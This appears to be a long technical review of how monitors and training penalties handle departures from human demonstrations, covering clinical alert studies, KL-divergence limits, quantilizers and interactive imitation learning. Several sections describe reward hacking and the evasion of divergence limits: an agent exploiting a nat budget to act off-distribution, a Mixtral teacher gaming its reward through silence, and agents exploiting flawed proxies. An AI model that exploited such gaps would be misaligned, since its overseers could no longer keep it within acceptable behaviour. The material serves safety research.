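Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2013), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, trained such a program on the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients and tested it on 1,608 later ones. For each patient and day, it estimated the probability of ordering various laboratory tests and drugs, given the patient's condition. The score of a decision y for a patient in condition x is

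1 − P(y | x).

If 95 per cent of similar patients receive a drug, leaving it out scores 0.95. The program recalculated the score using the patient's condition a day later and kept the lower of the two, so only a decision that remained unusual could cause a strong alert.

Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, reviewed 222 alerts. The researchers counted an alert as useful if at least two of the three physicians said it was, and 121 alerts (55 per cent) met this standard. The share rose from 25 per cent in the lowest range of scores to two thirds for scores of 0.8 or more.

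| Type of alert | Useful, score below 0.8 | Useful, score 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory test | 16 of 31 (52%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |
| Drug continued unexpectedly | 22 of 47 (47%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |
| Missing drug | 17 of 45 (38%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| All | 55 of 123 (45%) | 66 of 99 (67%) |

A threshold of 0.8 would have removed 68 of the 101 useless alerts, but also 55 of the 121 useful ones. The overall improvement is partly due to a change in the mix of alerts. Alerts about missing tests, which physicians found most useful at any score, made up 71 per cent of the strong alerts and only 25 per cent of the weaker ones. The score itself separated useful from useless alerts only modestly. A randomly chosen useful alert would have a higher score than a randomly chosen useless one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

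A ward using the program might see a different share of useful alerts, because the researchers chose the 222 alerts from 4,870 candidates, favouring alerts with high scores and patients with several alerts. Physicians also disagreed about which alerts were useful. Two physicians reviewing the same alerts agreed 59 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

Some of the useful alerts caught simple oversights. One patient's prescription for a thyroid hormone had run out after a week, and nobody had renewed it when the hospital stay was extended. Many of the false alerts happened because the program lacked information. In one case, it recommended heparin, a drug that prevents clots, for a patient who had gone back into surgery because of bleeding. That was recorded only in the written notes.

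Other false alerts occurred because clinicians chose a less common alternative. The program considered each drug separately, so if a doctor prescribed an equally good substitute, the program could report the usual drug as missing. A monitor makes the same mistake when it flags a robot for taking route B instead of an equally good route A.

Other studies found similar shares of useful alerts. In *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, physicians reviewed 400 alerts about missing drugs and tests and judged 52 per cent correct. *Better medicine through machine learning* (2018) describes a study of MedAware, a commercial program that flags unusual prescriptions. Three quarters of its alerts were valid according to patients' charts, and 75 per cent of those were clinically useful, so about 56 per cent of all its alerts were useful.

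Few clinical studies report how many cases a program misses. *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains* (2007) is an exception. Its program looked for unusual decisions about whether to admit patients with pneumonia to hospital. Half of the program's flags were correct, and it found 53 per cent of the cases it should have found. For every 100 such cases, it therefore raised 53 false flags and missed 47.

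All these figures come from past records, so they don't measure how busy clinicians respond to alerts. A trial that began in Pittsburgh in June 2025 tests this in intensive care. According to TrialX's *real time noma evaluation* (2026), a clinician checks each alert for relevance, then discusses the promising ones with the staff treating the patient, who may decide to do nothing. Syfrah (2025), which reproduces the trial's registration, gives an average of 30 alerts per unit per day, of which about five reach the treating staff. The other 25 or so are not necessarily false, but a clinician still has to spend time reviewing them.

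### Unusual is not the same as wrong

The robot monitors flag about 5 per cent of good runs, which is a false alarm rate, whereas the 45 per cent figure for heart surgery is the share of alerts that were useless. The two figures therefore don't show that the robot monitors are much better. The clinical false alarm rate is unknown because nobody reviewed the treatment decisions that the program did not flag, but it must have been tiny. The test records cover 20,664 patient-days and 742 possible tests and drugs, and the program had models for about two thirds of those tests and drugs, which makes roughly 10 million decisions. Even if all 4,870 candidate alerts had been useless, they would have amounted to about 0.05 per cent of those decisions.

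That low rate is not impressive either, because most of the 10 million decisions were trivial, such as not giving a drug that nobody would have considered. Adding easy cases lowers the false alarm rate without making the alerts more useful. Precision and the number of alerts per day are more informative for someone who has to respond to the alerts.

The two fields also use different standards for what counts as a false alarm. Robot researchers judge a flag by the outcome of the run. If the robot completes its task, any flag is a false alarm, and if it fails, a flag counts as correct even if the flagged action was harmless. A monitor that flagged a robot for taking a delivery through intensive care would therefore be marked wrong if the delivery arrived. Physicians can take account of rules and risks that the outcome leaves out, but they judge whether an alert is useful, which is slightly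 different from whether the decision was wrong. A reminder can be useful even if the original decision was defensible, and an alert about a real error is useless if the staff have already noticed it.

Both kinds of monitor flag actions for being rare, as a proxy for being wrong. Visweswaran, Mezger and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying deviations from usual medical care using a statistical approach*, note that unusual treatment may be intended and justified. Suppose a hospital robot takes A on 990 trips in 1,000, B on eight and D on two, and only D is unacceptable. A monitor that flags everything except A has a false alarm rate of only 0.8 per cent, but 80 per cent of its flags are wrong.

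A higher threshold improved precision for the heart surgery alerts, probably because a high score means that nearly all past clinicians made the same choice for similar patients. Such agreement suggests that few alternatives are acceptable, though it is weaker evidence if the clinicians all followed the same local habit instead of deciding independently.

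## Do limits on departure suppress good new behaviour?

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Google, which owned DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and Google DeepMind describes the move as pivotal and creative.

An action with that probability has a surprise of 9.21, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would flag it. The monitor would also flag Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which had the same estimated probability and led to his only win.

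The rules of Go determine who wins, so results can be used to test play without comparing it to human play. One win is weak evidence about any one move, because a strong player can win despite a mistake, but many games together are good evidence about a style of play. The subdominance method judges by results, which works better in Go than in a hospital because every legal move is acceptable and only winning counts.

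### Did human players become more inventive?

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program stronger than any human, to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. They also found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their records.

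After AlphaGo, players left the known sequences earlier and their moves improved. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game lowered a player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points, so newness, already a weak sign of a poor move, almost stopped being one. Flagging new moves would have been useless in either period, because 99 per cent of opening sequences become new by move 21.

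Memorising the programs' moves can't fully explain the changes in how people played. Shin and colleagues looked separately at the 60 per cent of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found a similar improvement. When they added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if those games had come before AlphaGo, the rise in novelty hardly changed. However, the study doesn't establish that novelty caused the improvement.

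Imitation did play a part. *PGD* (2022), which presents a large collection of professional Go games, reports that players chose the AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. So a move that is new to human Go can still be copied from an AI.

The period of rapid change also seems to have ended. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence began to rise around 2008, when earlier Go programs were improving, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. The paper also cites earlier research that found more novelty after players were exposed to AI, but also that they converged on fewer patterns.

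Chess shows signs of the same convergence. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped players by how much AI feedback they had received and found that groups with more feedback used a less diverse set of openings (a correlation of −0.59). *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of surveyed chess experts thought heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style. The survey records opinions, and the correlation could partly reflect which players seek feedback, but both fit the pattern in Go.

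If these players all study with the same program, their games will converge on fewer of the acceptable moves, and anyone who learns from those games will be more suspicious of the missing moves than they should be.

### How a penalty holds down a rare action

Developers can build a limit on departure into training, so that the agent pays for being unlike a person. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe this as the usual approach when developers fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning. The developer starts with a base policy π₀, which predicts what people would do, and trains a new policy π to maximise

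Σ π(a) × r(a) − λ × D(π ‖ π₀),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ sets the size of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total. This requires r(a) − λ × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) to be the same for every action the policy takes, which gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/λ) / Σ π₀(a′) × exp(r(a′)/λ).

If the base policy makes all actions equally probable, this is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, each action is also weighted by how often people take it.

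Suppose the base policy takes an ordinary action with probability 0.9999 and a rare one with probability 0.0001. The table shows how often the trained policy takes the rare action.

| Rare action | Extra reward | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good new idea | 0.1 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 69% |
| A forbidden shortcut | 0.5 | 1.5% | 69% | almost 100% |

When λ is 0.05, the penalty almost eliminates the good idea, but the policy still takes the forbidden shortcut most of the time. No value of λ makes the good idea more likely than the shortcut, because the formula contains only the reward and the base probability besides λ. The rare action becomes more likely than the ordinary one once its extra reward exceeds about 9.21 × λ, whether or not it breaks a rule.

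The exception is an action with a base probability of exactly zero, because its probability stays at zero however large its reward. If the base policy copied the raw frequencies of ten trips by A, the robot would never enter intensive care, but it would also never take B, even when a bed blocked A.

Instead of a penalty, a developer can set a limit on the total divergence over a whole task. Playing a move with certainty when a human would play it 1 time in 10,000 adds 9.21 nats (the unit of divergence with natural logarithms), so a limit of 10 nats per game would allow one move like move 37 but not two. Averaged over 100 moves, 10 nats is only 0.1 nats per move, so the average does not distinguish a single large departure from slight variation throughout.

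### Quantilizers

A quantilizer is a related method, which Cohen and colleagues note that Taylor investigated in 2016. It limits how much more often the agent can take any action than the base policy does. The program works in three steps:

1. Rank the possible actions by reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until together they make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability.
3. Choose among them at random, in the proportions the base policy would use.

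If q is 0.01, no action becomes more than 100 times as probable as it was under the base policy. This gives a simple bound for any cost that is never negative:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base policy.

The bound holds because each action's contribution to the expected cost grows by at most a factor of 1/q. The engineer needs to know that the base policy rarely incurs the cost, but not what the cost is. If people would enter intensive care on one trip in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will enter it on at most one trip in 100. By contrast, the divergence penalty with λ = 0.05 in the example above allowed the forbidden shortcut 69 per cent of the time.

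The same ceiling applies to good actions, so this quantilizer would play move 37 at most once in 100 opportunities, even if it rated the move the best available. Lowering q to 0.0001 would let it play the move every time, but also let it enter intensive care on every trip.

The bound also weakens quickly if the program selects again at every step. With q = 0.5 at each of 20 steps, a run can become 2^20 (about a million) times as probable as under the base policy. Ranking whole runs avoids this, but there are usually far too many possible runs to rank.

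### When the penalty permits bad behaviour

These limits work only if the base policy avoids the bad action, and a learned model of a person may not. The add-one model of the hospital worker gives D a probability of 1/14 because ten trips are not enough to rule it out. A robot that copies this model exactly has zero divergence from it, yet drives through intensive care on one trip in 14. If the worker would never take D, the robot's divergence from the worker is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that this can happen no matter how closely the model fits the person, because a small divergence from the model doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the person.

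The paper's main theorem shows how an agent could exploit such doubts. It assumes an idealised base policy that assigns weight to every computer program that might describe a trusted person's behaviour, with more weight on shorter programs. Any program that fits the record has a variant that acts identically until something unprecedented happens, then pursues the reward by any available means. The record provides no evidence against the variant, because the two programs have made identical predictions so far. The variant has less weight only because it is longer, with each extra bit halving its weight.

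If the extra instructions took 20 bits, the variant would have about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent could then adopt the variant's behaviour with a total departure of at most 20 × ln 2, or about 14 nats. Realistic instructions would be longer, but this limit doesn't grow with the length of the task. More demonstrations help very little, because even as they cover some events, other simple events keep occurring for the first time.

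No real system reasons over every possible program, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher received more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers used the original Mixtral as the base policy and limited the teacher's departure from it to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

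The trained teachers learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the departure from Mixtral came when the teacher first fell silent, because further silence was likely under Mixtral once the pattern was established. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than that of the 10-nat teachers 85 per cent of the time, and better than that of the 20-nat teachers 89 per cent of the time.

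A budget of 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of an event from 1 in 22,000 to certainty. The researchers doubt that a teacher would keep responding to a student with silence in even one of 22,000 real conversations. The agent had therefore stayed close to the model of human conversation but moved far from real human conversation. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per word had fallen. They therefore advise developers to track the total divergence.

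As the paper acknowledges, the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is a simple behaviour whether or not it earns a high reward. But it shows that a limit on divergence can fail to keep an agent human-like, even in a harmless conversation.

Cohen and colleagues propose giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one plausible model gives zero probability to staff taking D, the robot cannot take D. But a plausible model may also give zero probability to staff taking B, which would block B too. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such limit could hold back a system capable of outperforming people. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute their version.

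### Measuring where the agent goes

Changing the measure of divergence changes which departures a limit restricts most. One alternative is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a limit on this distance, only actions that maximise the reward become more probable. With a limit of 5 per cent, a robot could take D on 5 per cent of trips even if the base policy were a perfect copy of staff who never go there. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence would rule this out, because the divergence would be infinite.

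Designers also choose whether to compare actions or places. A robot that makes one wrong turn and then drives straight ahead may differ from its demonstrator in only one action out of 20, yet spend most of the trip in intensive care. An occupancy measure, which records how much of its time a policy spends in each state, would reflect the whole detour. A robot can also steer differently from a person but pass through the same rooms, in which case its actions would differ more than its occupancy.

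In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), researchers compared penalties on actions with penalties on occupancy. They trained agents on imperfect rewards, then measured how well the agents did by the true reward. Without any penalty, the agents exploited the flaws in their rewards in every environment. The researchers' theory favours penalties on occupancy that use the chi-squared divergence,

Σ P(s)² / Q(s) − 1,

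where P(s) and Q(s) are the shares of time that the agent and the base policy spend in state s. In the experiments, this divergence did about as well as Kullback–Leibler or better in every environment.

Chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than Kullback–Leibler divergence does. If an agent spends all its time in a state where the base policy spends 0.01 per cent, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 9.21 and the chi-squared divergence is 9,999. The heavier penalty is useful if the state is intensive care, but it would discourage a robot just as strongly from using a newly opened corridor.

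### When a valid alternative counts as a mistake

Tests can also penalise good departures. Some benchmarks for AI agents compare each step with a single recorded solution, known as a reference path. Suppose an agent has to send a meeting invitation, and can set the title, add a guest and attach a file in any order before sending it. An agent that picks one of the six valid orders at random always completes the task, but matches the reference path only one time in six.

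A test that checked only the finished invitation would accept all six orders. It would also accept an agent that read somebody's private messages to find the guest's address. A fair test therefore needs to check the result and separately check for forbidden steps, without requiring the recorded order.

People who teach robots can face the same problem before training begins. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, built a system that compares each new demonstrator with a policy based on the first operator. As the demonstrator moves the robot, the system shows green for actions compatible with that policy and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5 per cent of the steps are fully incompatible, the system rejects the demonstration and shows the person where they differed.

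In familiar situations, an action's score falls from 1 to 0 as its squared distance from the policy's prediction rises to a chosen limit. The researchers train five versions of the policy to judge familiarity. If their predictions differ widely, the situation counts as unfamiliar and any action scores 1. The scoring therefore allows new behaviour where the robot has little experience but discourages a second way of doing something the robot can already do.

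This has a practical reason. In one task, a robot had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The first operator tilted the pan forwards, but some later demonstrators tilted it sideways. Either method works for a person, but a robot trained on both moved sideways and forwards, then failed. The table shows how often robots succeeded before and after the researchers added demonstrations from new people.

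| Task | First operator only | With unguided demonstrations | With guided demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Putting a hammer in a drawer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Sliding an egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

Some of the benefit in the last two tasks may come from practice, because the same four people always gave their unguided demonstrations first. In the nut task, the researchers randomly assigned each of 16 people to one condition, and guidance still helped.

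The red light is useful for training, but it does not mean an action is wrong. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, if the first operator pours breakfast cereal before the milk, the system will steer everyone else towards doing the same, whatever they prefer.

The guidance also makes the accepted demonstrations poor evidence of what is forbidden. They will contain almost no sideways tilting because the system rejected it, not because it spoils the egg. An engineer who later trains a monitor on them should also keep the rejected demonstrations and record why the system rejected each one.

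### Variation as noise

Another approach accepts varied demonstrations but treats the variation as error. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, assume that all demonstrations are attempts to convey one consistent policy, and that clumsiness and inattention obscure it. Their program, Counter-BC, draws a circle of radius Δ around each recorded action to include other actions the person might have meant. It then looks for a policy that chooses confidently in every situation while staying inside the circles. When Δ is zero, the method is ordinary behavioural cloning.

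Counter-BC can produce good departures from the demonstrations. Twenty people used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, and they sometimes missed the puck. Over 50 trials per method, the robot hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with ordinary behaviour cloning or two other methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations. The robot improved on its teachers' recorded actions by doing what they had probably been trying to do.

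The assumption fails when people vary because there are several good options. Suppose half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left around a bed in the corridor and the other half steer 30 degrees right. If Δ is 30 degrees, driving straight ahead is within the allowed distance of every demonstration, so a policy that always drives into the bed fits the data as well as any policy can. If Δ is 10 degrees, no single angle is within the allowed distance of both groups.

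Sagheb and Losey found that performance rose as they increased Δ from zero, then fell once the program began to oversimplify the task. If Δ greatly exceeds the teachers' actual errors, the result can be worse than ordinary cloning. They recommend starting with a small Δ and increasing it gradually. An engineer should also check whether the demonstrations form separate clusters. Random errors usually scatter around one action, while two good methods tend to produce two clusters.

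### Copying habits along with rules

An agent can also stay too close to its demonstrators by treating everything they do as compulsory. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested this with language models that discussed difficult exam questions. A newcomer joined two established members who followed a hidden rule, such as including a lightning symbol in every message. If the newcomer broke the rule, the others refused to share their reasoning.

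The researchers used 48 such rules, most of them arbitrary so that the newcomer couldn't rely on what it had learned in training. A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions rarely learned the rule. The researchers then added a component that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's messages to fit. This helped, though the results varied greatly with the rule and the model.

In another experiment, individual members also had habits that nobody enforced. The models copied these habits along with the rule, and those that followed the rule best also copied the most. In one case, the rule required only the lightning symbol, but the model described it as also requiring a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones still copied the habits, but somewhat less.

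Wynn and colleagues then made copying a disadvantage by limiting messages to 200 words and giving members habits such as opening with a sonnet. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half. They conclude that the models kept copying even when they lost the benefit of the discussion by doing so. Confusion from the long, strange examples could explain part of the drop, so a direct count of copied habits would be stronger evidence. They contrast the models with children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a downside.

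These models had better evidence than ten delivery records provide, because they could use refusals to separate the rule from the habits. A penalty on divergence would reduce the incentive to use that evidence, because it would penalize the agent for dropping a habit as well as for breaking a rule.

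## What should an agent do when it cannot tell?

When an agent cannot tell from the demonstrations whether a departure is acceptable, it can copy the demonstrator, act and accept correction, ask first, or offer several actions and let a person choose. The best option depends on how likely the departure is to be unacceptable and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### When is a question worth asking?

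Suppose a hospital robot finds a new route that would save time if the hospital permits it, while the worker's usual route is still open. Taking a forbidden route costs 100, forgoing a good one costs 5 and asking costs 1. If p is the probability that the new route is unacceptable, the expected costs are:

- 100 × p for taking the new route.
- 5 × (1 − p) for copying the worker, because copying loses something only if the new route was fine.
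- 1 for asking, if the answer is always right.

Acting leads to the smallest loss when p is below 1 per cent, asking when p is between 1 and 80 per cent, and copying the demonstrator when p is above 80 per cent. A higher penalty for asking narrows the middle range at both ends.

| Cost of a query | Act if p is below | Ask if p is between | Copy if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% and 98% | 98% |
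| 1 | 1% | 1% and 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 3% | 3% and 40% | 40% |
| 4.5 | 4.5% | 4.5% and 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 4.8% | never | 4.8% |

Once a query costs more than about 4.76, the robot should never ask.

With these thresholds, a monitor can be useful even when most of its flags are false. The monitor above raised 9 correct flags and 49.5 false ones per 1,000 actions. If all 1,000 actions are departures of this kind, a flagged action has a 15 per cent chance of being unacceptable, so the robot should ask about it. An unflagged action has about a 0.1 per cent chance, so the robot should go ahead. The questions add 58.5 to the loss and the one missed action adds 100, for a total of 158.5. The total would be 1,000 if the robot always acted and 4,950 if it always copied.

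If route B is only as good as the demonstrated route A, the robot loses nothing by copying the demonstrator and should do so. It should ask about B only when B has some advantage, for example because a bed is blocking A.

Asking is also easier to justify when one answer applies to several deliveries. If it settles ten, a query with a penalty of 1 adds only 0.1 per delivery, and the first row of the table applies. But if someone would correct the robot after its first forbidden trip, acting risks the penalty of 100 only once, so the robot can still act when p is below 1 per cent.

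Mistaken answers make copying more attractive. If the person wrongly approves one in every 50 unacceptable routes, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 2p, and copying becomes the better choice when p exceeds 57 per cent rather than 80 per cent.

An agent can also ask by offering several actions, as the sepsis program does with near-equivalent doses. This helps when the person can easily compare the options. But if the person picks A over B, the choice doesn't show whether B was acceptable.

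### Learning from surprises

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) introduced a setting in which an agent acts and accepts correction on a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has a known reward, and the person adds a hidden reward that stays the same across tasks. For example, a car may earn its task reward by parking neatly, but the driver also cares about not boxing in the neighbours.

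For each task, the agent proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best possible by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour. Otherwise the person does nothing.

Suppose the only unknown is the penalty for entering intensive care, which must lie between −1 (a bonus) and 1. The true penalty is 0.9, and ε is 0.05. The robot estimates the penalty as the midpoint of the remaining range, and after each surprise it discards the half that the demonstration counts against.

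| Delivery | Extra task reward for D | Possible penalties | Estimate | Robot proposes | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0 | D | 0.4, a surprise |
| Urgent | 0.8 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | D | 0.1, a surprise |
| Urgent | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | D | 0.1, a surprise |
| Urgent | 0.8 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | A | 0 |

With d unknown quantities, the range becomes an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions. The agent's proposal looked at least as good as the demonstration under the reward at the centre, but was worse by more than ε under the true reward. The true reward must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre. The program keeps that half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around it, which has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old volume. It never discards a reward within ε/2 of the true one, so the shrinking has to stop. The number of surprises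 is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 101 surprises with three unknowns and 1,064 with ten. In the worst case, any program will face a number of surprises that grows at least in proportion to d × ln(1/ε). If the agent can choose its own tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations, because each task can test every part of the reward at once. However, a hospital is unlikely to arrange its deliveries to test the reward.

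If the robot takes B and B is as good as A, the loss is zero, so the person is not surprised and does not intervene. This is an advantage over a monitor that flags every mismatch, but it depends on the person judging routes by their value rather than their resemblance to A. If the person corrects the robot merely for not taking A when the two routes are equally good, the correction cannot eliminate the true reward, but the limit on surprises no longer holds. If B is better, such a correction may permanently eliminate the true reward.

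The method also needs a person to check every proposal. Amin and colleagues argue that this is reasonable because the person only has to notice that something is wrong. They add that a flaw nobody notices arguably should not count as a mistake. That may be fair for matters of taste, but an unnoticed trip through intensive care can still harm a patient. If the person sees only the finished delivery and not the plan, it is also too late to prevent the trip.

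### A robot that never stops asking

Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, describe an agent that starts with no knowledge of the task. As it practises, it requests a demonstration when its situation is unusually far from every demonstrated one, or when it has low confidence in its choice of action. The teacher can also correct it after a mistake.

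In a driving simulation, an agent that learned only from corrections needed 547 demonstrations and had 278 collisions during training. An agent that learned from both questions and corrections needed 703 demonstrations and had 188 collisions. Adding questions therefore took about 1.7 extra demonstrations for each collision prevented, which is worthwhile if collisions do serious damage. An agent that learned only from questions needed just 504 demonstrations, but it still had a collision rate of 1.9 per cent after training, while the other two had none. All these figures come from a single teacher, who was one of the researchers.

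The confidence rule fails when several actions are equally good. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, a teacher will sometimes go left and sometimes right. The robot then sees different actions in nearly identical situations, so its confidence stays low and it asks the teacher again. More demonstrations don't solve the problem, because they also include both actions.

Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, solves it by representing the choice explicitly. After each update, the program:

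1. Finds the demonstrations that it cannot classify with confidence.
2. Groups those that lie close together.
3. Gives any group with more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions a temporary label, such as "left or right".
4. Retrains with the new labels. When the robot is in such a region, it picks one of the actions at random, in the proportions the teacher used.

The program then restores the original labels, so a group that formed only because data were scarce can dissolve later.

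She tested this on recordings of a humanoid robot walking around a post. Across 20 random orderings of the same 50 recordings, the original program learned to act without further questions in 20 per cent of cases, and the new one in 90 per cent. The average number of demonstrations fell from 100 to 67. Most of the reduction came from the regions with a choice, where the average fell from 43 to 15.

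The remedy assumes that every action in the mixture is valid. Inconsistent demonstrations can also come from faulty sensors or a teacher's mistakes, and the robot would then repeat those errors at random. The remedy also does not help with an acceptable action that the teacher never shows. After ten trips by A, the robot is confident that the worker would take A, so it would not ask about B, even though the trips do not show whether the hospital would accept B.

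### Handing over control

Many later methods build on DAgger, which collects an expert's actions in the situations the learner reaches and then retrains the learner. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), labelling every situation takes a lot of expert effort. Some versions therefore let the expert decide when to take over, while others let the robot decide when to hand over control.

SafeDAgger hands control to the person when it predicts that the robot's action will differ too much from the person's. LazyDAgger uses the same signal but keeps the person in control for longer. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that predicted disagreement is a flawed measure of risk. A large difference may be harmless while a robot's gripper moves through empty space, but a small one can ruin a grasp.

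ThriftyDAgger instead hands over control if the situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the policy disagree. Risk is 1 minus an estimate of the robot's chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. The table compares the methods on a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg. The first two columns of numbers are averages for successful training runs.

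| Method | Handovers per run | Human actions per run | Successes without help, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger, in which the person decides | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73 |

ThriftyDAgger interrupts the person least often but keeps them busy the longest. Whether that saves effort depends on how long it takes to switch attention. On these averages, ThriftyDAgger is less work than SafeDAgger if each switch takes longer than about eight actions, and less work than LazyDAgger if each switch takes longer than about 52 actions.

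Switching control between robot and human probably mattered in a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Over 350 time steps, SafeDAgger interrupted them 22.1 times on average, LazyDAgger 10.0 times and ThriftyDAgger 7.9 times. The robots completed 3.0, 5.1 and 9.2 tasks respectively.

ThriftyDAgger sets its thresholds from a budget. In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues set them so that about 1 per cent of past situations counted as novel and 1 per cent as risky. A budget limits the demands on the supervisor's time, but it does not establish that a question is worth the interruption. The riskiest 1 per cent of situations might all be safe, or the next 10 per cent might be dangerous too.

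Measuring novelty by disagreement between policies also brings back the problem of equally good actions, as Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) point out in *Diff-DAgger*. If a robot can go around a circle in either direction, one copy of the policy may go left and another right, each with high confidence.

The remedy uses a diffusion policy, which learns to recover good actions from random noise. The robot adds noise to its current plan and measures the error when the policy tries to restore it. A plan that goes clearly left or right resembles the training data, so the error is low. The robot asks for help only if the error stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. This method scored 39.0 per cent higher than the earlier ones on a measure that combines the share of failures predicted with the share of warnings that were right. It also raised the task completion rate by 20.6 per cent. The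 robot would still tend to ask about a good route that nobody had demonstrated, which is sensible if answering takes little effort.

*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes a robot that learns when to ask for help by imitating when a person would step in, so it asks less often as it improves. In simulated driving and grid worlds, the method needed fewer interventions than earlier ones. The experiments included no real people, who might step in just because the robot was doing something unfamiliar.

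### Asking when mistakes are permanent

Corrections come too late if a mistake is irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent cannot tell from its observations which is which, just as the delivery records cannot show whether D is forbidden or merely new. It needs outside help, which these theories provide through a mentor who can show what they would do.

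Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that considers many possible models of the world. It keeps enough of the most probable models to cover, say, 95 per cent of its belief, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result among them. It tends to defer to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given kind of event.

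That last guarantee does not require anybody to list the dangers in advance. But useful events can be unprecedented too, so an agent this cautious may not use a good new corridor until the mentor tries it. The proofs also assume that the agent's models include the true world, and the calculations are too large to carry out in general.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply similar caution to imitation. Their agent gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns it, as in the limit that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed. It asks with the remaining probability. Suppose one model predicts that the worker takes A on 90 per cent of trips and B on 10 per cent, while another predicts 60 and 40 per cent. The robot takes A with probability 0.6, takes B with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If both models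 predicted that the worker chooses A and B equally often, the robot would never ask.

This avoids the problem in Confidence-Based Autonomy, because the agent asks when it is unsure how the demonstrator chooses, not because the demonstrator's choices vary. In a simulated travel agency with 531,441 candidate models, the agent asked about 487 questions in 32,768 steps. But most steps involved no client request, so it asked for help with roughly 4 per cent of the requests.

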